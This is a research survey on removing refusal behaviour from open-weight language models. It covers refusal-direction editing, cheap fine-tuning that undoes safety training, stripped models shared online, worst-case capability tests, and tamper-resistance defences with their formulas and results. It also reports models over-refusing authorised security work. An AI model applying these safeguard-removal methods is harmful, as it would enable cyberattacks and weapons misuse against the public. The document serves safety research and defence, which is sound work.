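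People can sometimes get past a model's refusals without editing the model. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 can build complete cyber exploits without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. According to Stokel-Walker, the same research found that the model complied with every harmful request in another set of tests once its safety restrictions were gone. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, and say these techniques all failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

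### One direction or several

Researchers disagree about whether a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), the main challenge to that view, reports experiments on Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. These found groups of up to five directions, at right angles to one another, that each controlled refusal. Any blend with positive amounts of each direction in a group also controlled refusal, and the paper calls the resulting region a "concept cone". On this account, the direction that Arditi and colleagues found is one of infinitely many that control refusal.

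Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, studied other reasons for refusing besides danger. A model may also refuse a request because it is incomplete, assumes the model has a body, or asks for something the model can't do. The researchers derived directions for 11 sets of requests that models refuse for these various reasons, including danger. Most pairs of directions had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, so the directions were clearly different.

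Yet steering along any of these directions had nearly the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength, the models refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in much the same proportions whichever direction they used. The choice of direction did change the style of the refusal. For example, one direction made a model cite a policy, while another made it ask for missing information. The researchers looked for an explanation using public feature dictionaries, including Gemma Scope, and found a core of features that many kinds of refusal share, along with more specialised features that affect the wording.

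When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals largely disappeared, and so did most mistaken refusals of harmless requests. But the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction derived from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed every kind of refusal.

Hadetskyi and colleagues found similar differences between topics. In the five models they compared, the refusal directions for violence and illegal goods were almost the same, with a similarity of 0.94. The cybersecurity direction was the most distinct, with similarities of 0.56 to 0.70 to the others, which may be why they could remove part of it separately. But their edit was rarely so selective in other models. On average across all 24 models, an edit aimed at cybersecurity reduced refusals of misinformation requests even more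 than refusals of cybercrime requests.

These findings are compatible, because a model can represent refusal in many ways and still have one main control that turns it on or off. Young's review of the dispute also points out that finding several directions doesn't prove that an attacker has to remove several. For ordinary safety refusals in models of moderate size, the evidence suggests that removing one is often enough.

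The dispute matters to developers because many defences target the method for finding a single direction. If any of several directions can be used to switch refusal off, a model that withstands one edit in testing may fail against another, and the developer may have false confidence in it. But each extra direction an attacker removes also weakens the model's other abilities. If a developer could make refusal depend on many directions that the model also needs for useful work, removing it would do more damage to the model.

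Models seem to represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in different languages, describes an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues found a different direction for each. A jailbreak could stop a model from refusing while its activations still marked the request as harmful. Similarly, after Kuo and colleagues removed the refusal direction from a small Llama model, harmful and harmless requests still produced clearly different activations before the model began to answer.

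If this holds more widely, a company that runs models for customers could use a probe to detect harmful requests even when a customer has uploaded a model with its refusals removed. The probe would have the usual weaknesses, and it wouldn't help when someone runs the model on their own computer.

### Side effects

Early tests suggested that the edit did little damage. Arditi and colleagues compared edited models with the originals on general knowledge, science questions and school maths, and mostly found little change. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on it. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models often refuse to discuss. Hadetskyi and colleagues also found almost no loss of general knowledge. The largest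 drop among their 24 models was 2.8 points.

Young found that people who make these edits may miss larger losses of ability. To limit damage, they often do a quick check of how much an edit changes the model's probabilities for the first token of its answers to harmless prompts. Young compared this check with five tests of knowledge, maths, following instructions and programming, and found no correlation with the average loss of ability across 56 edited models. This is unsurprising, since the first word of an answer reveals little about whether the program that follows it will run.

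Most of the losses were small. Across the 42 models in the main comparison, each model's average score changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. But one further edit, of a new Gemma model, passed the quick check and still lowered the model's average score by 21 points and its score on one programming test by 53. A slower check, which measured how much the edit changed the probabilities of entire answers, predicted lost ability better, though still imperfectly.

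Tests of ability can also miss changes in how a model makes decisions. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had models predict each week whether the shares of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. The study used a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model, each in its original form and in a stripped version published by someone else. Each of the four made five predictions per company per week for 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600. All four received the same evidence and instructions, and neither original ever refused the task.

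The models stripped of refusals were more optimistic. The Gemma version predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the Qwen version 7.4 points more often. The difference also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market doesn't explain it. When the models had to argue against their own predictions, the stripped versions wrote more but used fewer words of doubt and risk. In the Qwen version, such words fell from about 3.5 to 1.3 per hundred words.

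After the edit, stated confidence fell very slightly in the Gemma model and rose by 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the Qwen model. If the edit simply made models less inhibited, both would probably have become more confident. The edit changed the models' inclinations but not their skill at predicting the market, which was poor in all four.

Only the increase in optimism confirmed a prediction that Fafuła had registered in advance. Both stripped models came from the same publisher, and the study used one task in one language, Polish, so the same shift might not appear elsewhere. The stripped Gemma model also came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła had to discard the first run and repeat it. Someone who downloads a stripped model to use as an agent may get other faults along with the missing refusals.

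### Stripped models in circulation

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from using the internet, published a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It asked the models for help with terrorist activities and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each request was a single question, with no follow-up or jailbreak. The models fully refused 57% of the requests. For another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it.

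Two of the 27 were stripped models that anyone could download, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Two models are too few to show what is typical, and the pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had identified. But the results fit the laboratory studies, and they came from models that other people had already made and shared. The models' overall compliance ranged from 17% to 42%, depending on the purpose the user stated, so the baseline for judging stripped models is partial refusal.

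Most people who want a model with its refusals removed can download one instead of making it. Stokel-Walker's count of more than 6,500 such models on Hugging Face in July is a count of uploads, so it may include many versions of the same model. It also doesn't show how many people use them or how well the removal worked.

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy is much less clear about models that merely lack refusals, since their makers may not have designed them for any of those purposes. In early October the company took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. The same uploader's other stripped models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3, as did a model that a different uploader described as able to produce working ransomware. Hugging Face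 did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not the others. Stokel-Walker adds that the issue has become more important since Nvidia, which published the industry's letter in favour of open weights, bought Hugging Face.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone creates an obvious further risk. The developer of one removal tool said the edit merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Andy Arditi, who led the 2024 research, said he felt "a bit torn". The 2024 paper argued that the method would not greatly change the risk of publishing weights, because fine-tuning could already remove refusals.

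Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026) describes an American start-up that removes refusals from open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, and sells access to them through an API. Its intended customers include security teams, malware analysts and banks that want to test their AI agents. The company says its edit leaves the model's coding and cybersecurity skills almost intact, but the evidence comes from its own tests. The magazine points out that the service also makes misuse easier, because customers don't have to download and run a huge model themselves.

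According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), the start-up's models still will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that an American company was selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight. No federal policy requires American developers to build particular safeguards into their models, but a hosted service is easier to supervise than a downloaded model.

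### Security work and mistaken refusals

Defenders of models with refusals removed point out that ordinary models often refuse legitimate work. For example, a security team with permission to attack a client's network needs much the same help as a criminal. Hadetskyi and colleagues say that a model without refusals can carry out far more of such an attack on its own.

Network defenders run into the same problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines requests from a national cyber-defence competition for students. Safety-trained models refused some of these requests, even though the participants had permission for everything they did. Explaining that the work was authorised did not reliably help and may have led to more refusals. Models can't easily use such an explanation, because an attacker can write the same words.

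Stripped models also help researchers study over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Young gave the edited models 350 harmless prompts, many worded to sound dangerous. Mistaken refusals fell significantly in 41 of the 42 models in the main comparison. This result and the experiments by Joad and colleagues suggest that justified and mistaken refusals share much of the same mechanism, so a developer who strengthens one may also strengthen the other.

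An edit that removes only cybersecurity refusals would suit security teams better than one that removes all refusals, and the work on Kimi K2 was an attempt to make such an edit. The edited model still refused many requests on other topics, but it answered more than half of the team's requests about violating someone's privacy. The security company has not published the edited weights.

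## Whether interpretability adds to what retraining already allows

If Arditi and colleagues were right that fine-tuning could already remove refusals, keeping interpretability research secret would do little to protect open models. Evidence from fine-tuning largely supports their claim, although direct editing has some advantages over retraining.

### The falling cost of fine-tuning

About six months before the refusal direction became public, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish retrained Meta's Llama 2 chat models to comply with harmful requests (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023). They used one graphics processor and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 95% of the team's 783 harmful requests. The retrained model refused five (0.6%) and scored one point higher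 than the original on each of two standard tests of ability. It also answered most requests about copyright, which its training examples didn't cover.

By July 2024, the computing cost of removing safety training had fallen to under $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and under 50 cents for the 8-billion-parameter version, according to *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024). The larger model took 45 minutes and the smaller one five, and newer methods cut these times further. Volkov estimated that the computing needed fell from hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

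The drop from $200 to $2.50 looks bigger than it was because the first figure includes the cost of making the training examples, while the second covers only computing. Volkov reused examples from the earlier projects. Still, an attacker may not need many examples. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed safeguards from Llama 3 models of several sizes using 51 harmful requests and matching answers.

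Volkov points out that whoever does the training can share the result as a file of less than 100 megabytes, which others can add to their own copies of the model.

### Fine-tuning and direct editing compared

At these prices, cost is hardly a reason to choose one route over the other. The figures below come from different teams and models, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| | Fine-tuning | Editing the refusal direction |
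|---|---|---|
| Computing cost for 70 billion parameters | Under $2.50 | Under $5 |
| Data | Harmful requests with compliant answers, from 51 to thousands | Harmful and harmless requests, without answers |
| Skill | Ordinary training methods | Some knowledge of the model's internals |
| Speed | 30 to 45 minutes for 70 billion parameters | No training, but often many trial versions |
| Damage to the model | Answers 10 to 30 points worse after training on a small dataset | Usually slight, occasionally severe |

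The clearest difference is that fine-tuning damages a model more than editing does. Dombrowski and colleagues applied both methods to the same Llama 3 models, then had another language model grade their answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. The fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, though the loss shrank as the models got larger. The edited models scored about the same as the originals.

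Multiple-choice tests did not reveal this loss. Lermen et al. and Volkov relied on such tests when they reported that fine-tuning did little harm to their models, so they may have missed some of the damage. They also trained on far more examples, which may have reduced the damage. Even so, this is the best evidence that interpretability gave attackers something useful. Someone without the time or skill to build a good training set can do less damage to a model by editing it than by fine-tuning it.

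People adopted the method quickly. Volkov notes that a high-quality copy of Llama 3 70B, with its safeguards removed by direct editing, was available 20 days after Meta released the model.

Fine-tuning is more dependable, however. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, and a form of fine-tuning produced the most harmful answers in 14 of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for harmful answers was 0.84 for the strongest method and 0.81 to 0.82 for more ordinary fine-tuning. For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised the score above 0.74 while the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a knowledge test.

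This comparison can't show that fine-tuning beats direct editing, because none of the nine attacks edited the refusal direction. The only attack on a model's internals changed its activations as it ran and had a fairly mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But Hadetskyi and colleagues had found that direct editing removed many refusals from some models and none from others. An attacker whose edit fails can fine-tune the model instead, so a developer gains little if a model resists only editing.

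### Willingness and ability

Both routes make a model more willing to answer, which is a different thing from making it able to answer well. Dombrowski and colleagues combine the two in a rough measure:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about subjects related to weapons or cyberattacks that the model gets right, and the compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. The largest Llama 3 model got about 85% of the biology questions right. Such a model would score 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04 with a compliance rate of 5%, and 0.81 with a rate of 95%. The smallest model got about 55% right, so the same change in compliance would raise its score from 0.03 to 0.52.

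Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. After the team removed the safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%, while accuracy barely changed. The original models already had the knowledge needed to answer, and larger models had more of it.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure uses harmless multiple-choice questions, and that a model might do worse on the dangerous tasks they stand in for. Retraining can also raise compliance while reducing ability, leaving a model that may agree to everything but be of little use. When Hossain and colleagues trained one Qwen model for maximum harmfulness, with no limit on the damage to its abilities, its score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

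In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) measured compliance and ability separately. They gave three small Qwen models 30 legitimate security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and ten requests for misuse. Erasing the refusal direction raised unsafe compliance with the misuse requests from 0.10 to 0.47, but the average score on the security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

Removing refusals could have improved the models' results on the security tasks only a little, because they had refused just 17% of them. Even perfect answers to those would have raised their average score to at most 0.63. Most of their failures came from lack of skill. Fine-tuning the models on 240 examples of security work raised the score to 0.87, and unsafe compliance was only 0.13.

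The exact numbers may not carry over to other models, because the three tested had at most 3 billion parameters, there were only ten misuse requests, and the scoring followed simple rules. The effect on misuse was also erratic, since removing four directions at once instead of one left unsafe compliance at 0.10. But the main result is what one would expect, because editing out refusals doesn't teach a model anything new.

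Removing refusals matters more when the model already has the skill to do what it refuses. In its pilot, Tech Against Terrorism addressed this by grading how much models' answers added to what a web search would have found. For each request, an AI agent ran equivalent searches and collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time.

About a third of the responses gave real help beyond the search results. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went further than public sources, and nine gave accurate operational detail. Twenty-five of the 27 models still had their safeguards.

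A model was counted if it gave even one such answer, so the figures don't show how often models give them. The organisation also didn't test whether anyone could carry out a plan with the model's help. The comparison still weakens the objection that a willing model only repeats what anyone can find online.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

A well-funded attacker can remove a model's refusals and also train it to be better at dangerous work. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried this at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

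They first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its performance on standard tests. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

The biology version improved substantially. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability. The model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team trained it specifically for that.

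The cybersecurity version hardly improved on the original, which had never refused these tests, so the team had no refusals to remove. It scored slightly higher on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and every version failed in simulated networks unless it received hints. The browser didn't help much either. Most failures came from general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach too early.

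OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that neither version reached "High" capability, the company's threshold for serious concern. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. On outside biology tests, the retrained model did about as well as o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. The team had not retrained DeepSeek-R1 or the other open models in the same way, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do with retraining.

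These results are reassuring only about gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach the "High" threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. By 2026 GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help.

The experiment also shows that a rich attacker has little need for interpretability. For its worst case, OpenAI chose further training, which both removed the refusals and taught the model new skills. Editing the refusal direction could only have removed the refusals. Such editing matters most to people with modest resources who want to use abilities that a model already has.

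### When there is little to remove

For some tasks, an attacker needs neither interpretability nor retraining. In July 2026, days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested the model. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

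K3 does refuse other requests. Agarwal found that the official weights, without Moonshot's filter, refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts. In the institutes' cyber tests, limited ability held K3 back. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 tests of exploit development, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so in an average of 20.

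UK AISI and CAISI take K3's success in the simulated network as evidence that it can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone has given it a way in. The network had no active defenders, so one success does not mean that K3 could break into a well-protected company. A developer that tested only how well its model's refusals withstand tampering would miss this kind of risk, because K3 did not refuse to carry out the attack.

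### Whether to publish interpretability research

Researchers were debating whether to publish interpretability work before anyone had identified the refusal direction, but they were worried about faster AI progress rather than the removal of safeguards. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) asked whether a better understanding of neural networks would speed up that progress more than it improved safety. They thought there was no general answer and suggested that researchers first show risky findings to a few trusted people and publish the rest widely.

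Hobbhahn and Chan noted that interpretability had so far contributed to very few advances in capability, but this might be only because it was not yet very good. They expected its value for safety and for building stronger models to grow together.

H3, a new language model design that drew on interpretability findings, was one possible warning. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* wrote that H3 helped start the discussion but should not change anyone's views much.

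The people whose replies Hobbhahn and Chan collected disagreed sharply. Neel Nanda, who later co-wrote the paper on the refusal direction, wanted a large and open field and thought newcomers worried far too much about causing harm. Nate Soares would have preferred a community that shared its findings freely among members and kept them from everyone else. Stephen Casper argued that it may often be better not to do work that is too dangerous to publish.

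One reader of the post argued that secrecy would hold interpretability tools back, because they will become good only if thousands of people use, criticise and improve them, as happened with other software. Another admired Anthropic's published work on how language models compute but thought that publishing it had probably done harm, because it also inspired people designing more powerful models.

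Advocates of secrecy mostly worried about deep insights that might come later, but removing refusals by using the refusal direction took only a simple measurement. Soares's closed community would have had trouble containing this method. Volkov describes the edit as a stronger version of a steering technique that other researchers had published in 2023, and anyone with a model's weights could have tried that technique on refusals.

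As a compromise, researchers who study attacks publish their results but withhold some of what an attacker would need to reproduce them. Lermen and colleagues kept their retrained models, training data and exact methods private. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in outline, and Isaac and Gervais withheld their altered models. Dombrowski and colleagues published a set of dangerous questions without the answers.

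Withholding data and finished models makes sense because they would save an attacker work. But it doesn't keep the basic method secret, since fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests uses the same techniques as any other fine-tuning.

### Who gains more from the knowledge

Developers can edit a model directly to find out what it can do without its refusals. Because direct editing usually does little damage to the model, it may show these abilities more accurately than fine-tuning on a few examples. Such tests are badly needed because safeguards can hide differences in capability. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the original Llama models scored about the same on effective dangerous capability whatever their size, apart from one that complied more readily. They could see how much more dangerous the larger models might be only after removing the safeguards.

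The same research helps people build probes that detect harmful requests and study mistaken refusals. It also lets outsiders check claims that a model is safe to release, which they could not do if only attackers and developers knew how refusals worked.

Attackers have an advantage in timing. Developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so a new way to remove refusals works immediately on old releases. Defenders benefit only if the developer acts on the finding in the next release, and few developers have published any tampering tests.

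Even so, the evidence favours publishing research on how refusal works. Attackers could already remove safeguards by retraining, which was cheap and more dependable than using the refusal direction, and they still could if interpretability researchers stopped publishing. The refusal direction made removal more convenient and the resulting models' answers somewhat better. That is a real drawback, and it may have led more people to make stripped models, but secrecy could not reverse it now.

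The case for caution would be stronger if a discovery gave attackers something that retraining could not, such as an easy way around a safeguard that withstands fine-tuning. It would then be reasonable to warn developers before publishing the details, though the warning could protect only models they had not yet released. Kuo and colleagues came close to this when they tried direct editing on copies of Llama with defences meant to resist fine-tuning.

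## Training refusals to survive edits

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of open-weight models have mostly borrowed safeguards designed for models behind an API, where users cannot change the weights. Researchers have since proposed dozens of alternatives. Some spread refusal more widely through the model or its answers, some simulate the attack during training, and others disguise the refusal direction or make fine-tuning backfire. Nearly all do well in the tests their inventors chose, but when other teams have tested them, most have failed against at least one cheap attack, and several have made the model much less useful.

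### Spreading refusal more widely

A chat model usually refuses in the first few words of its answer. A method called extended refusal trains it to spread the refusal over many more tokens. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, note that the method's inventors tested it only against edits based on the standard estimate of the refusal direction, so its resistance to other edits is unclear.

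Developers can also begin earlier, in pretraining. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with different combinations of safety measures. These measures were filtering the text, rewriting unsafe passages as lessons or warnings, labelling harmful text, and adding examples of refusal. When the researchers suppressed the refusal direction, the version with all the measures kept most of its refusals, while versions with fewer measures generally lost more.

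The test used only 50 harmful prompts, and the edit may have been weak. The edit removed no refusals from a Qwen3 model, whereas direct edits in *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) made an undefended Qwen3 model answer 91% of harmful requests.

### Rehearsing the edit during training

If a model's refusals depend on one direction in its activations, a developer can train it to refuse while that direction is suppressed, as a method called ReFAT does. The model then has to learn another way to represent refusal.

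Kuo and colleagues proposed a variant, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each training step, the software makes a temporary copy of the model and removes the refusal direction at the layer where doing so causes the most damage. It then adjusts the real model so that the edited copy becomes worse at producing harmful answers. A separate loss term trains the unedited model to refuse. Kuo and colleagues meant ART to supplement other defences.

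### Hiding the direction

Several defences try to spoil the comparison of harmful and harmless requests that attackers use to find the refusal direction.

AMRA, the method in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026), changes a model's weights so that the refusal signal comes out as a small random vector, or alias. It then adjusts the later layers that read the signal so that they treat the alias as they treated the original.

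Muhamed and colleagues add a stronger decoy signal instead of disguising the refusal signal. They repurpose a few neurons that contribute little to the model, making them respond to harmful requests with a large activation at right angles to the refusal direction. This decoy dominates the attacker's comparison, so the attacker mostly removes the decoy and leaves the refusal mechanism in place. The method runs in about two minutes on a single processor, compared with one to 15 hours for the defences that retrain the model. The decoys need careful design, since random ones reduced the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B only from 85% to 72%.

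Brugere and colleagues' defence, INSEP, trains the model until harmful and harmless requests look alike along the refusal direction. It measures the gap between them as:

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average scores of harmful and harmless requests along the direction, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances, which measure how widely the scores are spread. If the averages are 10 and 2 and both variances are 4, then d = 64 / 8 = 8, and the two groups are easy to tell apart. If training moves the averages to 6 and 5, d falls to 1/8 and the groups mostly overlap, so an attacker learns little by comparing the two groups. Lowering d alone could destroy refusal, so INSEP also trains the model to reproduce its original refusals and answers to harmless requests.

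Truong warns that aliases are useless if the attacker can get the original model. The same is true of the other defences here, so all of them can protect only new releases.

### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa and colleagues designed their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), to withstand fine-tuning. During training, a simulated attacker repeatedly fine-tunes the current model for 64 steps. The software measures how well the attack worked, then adjusts the model's weights from before the attack so that similar attacks will work less well. It minimises this loss:

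loss(θ) = λ₁ · average[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ) + ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, measures the attacker's success, averaged over several kinds of attack. In the refusal experiments, this loss is high when the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals.

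L_retain protects the model's usefulness. Its first part, L_LM, is the ordinary error in predicting harmless text. The second is the squared distance between the model's activations on that text, h(x), and its activations before this training began, h₀(x). The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resisting attacks and staying useful.

Calculating exactly how a small change in θ alters the outcome of a whole attack would be impractical. The researchers therefore treat the attack's changes to the weights as fixed, which makes the calculation feasible but approximate.

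The choice of L_TR strongly affects how well TAR works. When the team used TAR to block knowledge about weapons, they first tried to maximize the attacker's training error. The model learned to make the error jump for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered quickly. Rewarding the attacked model for being uncertain about its next word worked much better and eventually held back the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

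SEAM, a method by Wang and colleagues, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Fine-tuning follows a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the error on the training examples. According to Kuo and colleagues, SEAM includes this term in its loss:

L_SD = cos(g_harmful, g_harmless)

The two g's are the gradients for harmful and harmless examples. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training pushes the cosine towards −1, so that each step towards harmful answers is also a step away from useful ones. SEAM has two further terms, one that makes the model worse at producing harmful answers and one that trains it to refuse.

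TAR and SEAM are designed to resist attackers who fine-tune the model. Editing out the refusal direction does not use gradient descent, so neither design directly guards against it.

### Reported gains and their costs

The results below are not directly comparable because the tests and scales differ. The ReFAT figures come from Muhamed and colleagues and the SEAM figures from Kuo and colleagues. Both groups were presenting their own defences. The other figures come from each defence's inventors.

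| Defence | Model | Test | Undefended → defended | Cost to usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | Llama 3 8B | Attack success, direct edits | 85.1% → 4.4% | Answers 60% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 95% |
| ART | Gemma 3 1B | Attack success, direct edits | 93% → 49% | Refuses 11% of harmless requests, up from 0% |
| Refusal aliases | Llama 3 8B | Refusal score after a direct edit | 5.69 → 7.85 (+2.16 points) | School maths: 70.2% → 68.8% |
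| Refusal aliases | Gemma 2 9B | Refusal score after a direct edit | −16.01 → −1.31 (+14.70 points) | School maths: 56.2% → 33.6% |
| Decoys | Llama 3 8B | Attack success, direct edits | 85.1% → 1.8% | Conversation score: 7.89 → 7.38 out of 10 |
| INSEP | Qwen2.5 7B | Harm score from 0 to 1, direct edit | 0.80 → 0.05 | Very small |
| TAR | Llama 3 8B | Attack success, five fine-tuning attacks | 72.5% → 63.9% | Conversation score: 8.1 → 6.3 out of 10 |
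| SEAM | Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success, fine-tuning | 76.6% → 73.4% | General knowledge: 68% → 63% (separate experiment) |

The gains from refusal aliases are measured in points on a refusal score, not percentages of requests. On Gemma, the score rose by 14.70 points but was still negative, and Truong acknowledges that the attack partly succeeds.

TAR's effect on refusals is small relative to its drawbacks, but it did much better at blocking knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues tried 26 fine-tuning attacks on a model with TAR. Averaged across the attacks, the attacked model answered 35% of biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 61% for the best rival method. Guessing would score 25%. But TAR reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects from 67% to 55%. The researchers also found that TAR was less consistent against attacks unlike those used in training.

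### Direct edits against fine-tuning defences

Kuo and colleagues tested whether defences against fine-tuning also stop direct edits. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM and TAR, removed the refusal direction, and measured the attack success rate on three public sets of harmful requests. The table shows the rates before and after the edit.

| Set of requests | Ordinary refusal training | SEAM | TAR |
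|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM made the unedited model refuse more reliably but did little to preserve those refusals after an edit. In the figures for both the SEAM-trained and undefended models, a request counts as answered if any of 96 edited versions answered it.

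TAR seems to hold up much better, but the paper's tables give conflicting results. A second table gives TAR's result on HarmBench as 77%, although its caption describes the same full search that produced the 33%. A later comparison of five defences gives TAR's result on BeaverTails as 83% instead of 26%. TAR's resistance to direct edits may therefore depend heavily on how it was trained and tested, so anyone who quotes a single figure should say which comparison it comes from. The copy with TAR was also less capable, scoring 47% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 68% for the original.

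The proposed remedy, ART, helped against direct edits. On a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, it cut the attack success rate from 93% to 49% alone, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. These reductions are 16 to 44 percentage points, compared with the 10 to 20% given in the abstract for a wider set of attacks.

On Llama 3.1 8B, ART alone reduced the success rate of direct edits from 99% to 65% but made no difference to fine-tuning, which still succeeded 77% of the time. Combining ART and TAR gave the best balance, with success rates of 67% for direct edits and 43% for fine-tuning. An attacker who can choose between the methods would still succeed on about two thirds of requests. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection will require removing harmful knowledge, because a model that keeps it can be made to reveal it.

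### Fine-tuning against the same defences

In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues raised 21 models above 0.74 on their harmfulness scale, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that already had defences such as ReFAT and TAR. For each model, they searched for the most damaging version of each of the nine attacks. They used the defended models published by the inventors of each defence, so poor reproduction of the defences can't explain the result.

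TAR was the only one of the five that clearly lowered the worst-case score, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But even before any attack, the model with TAR scored 18% on a difficult knowledge test, compared with 45% for the original. Part of the drop came from failing to give answers in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, using the settings the inventors recommended. Four defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on both chat models. Two others nearly destroyed the Llama models' knowledge without making them safe. TAR again helped slightly on one model and had no effect on the other two.

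Most of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. In a smaller test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and Llama 3 70B, which then had harmfulness scores of 0.86 and 0.93, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

### Why published results overstate durability

The inventors of a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against. Brugere and colleagues surveyed earlier defences against direct edits and found that none of their inventors had tested more than one such attack. A defence that stops one attack can fail against another. When Muhamed and colleagues tested ReFAT on Llama 3 8B, the standard edit succeeded only 4.4% of the time, but an automated removal tool succeeded 85.3% of the time, almost as often as against the undefended model.

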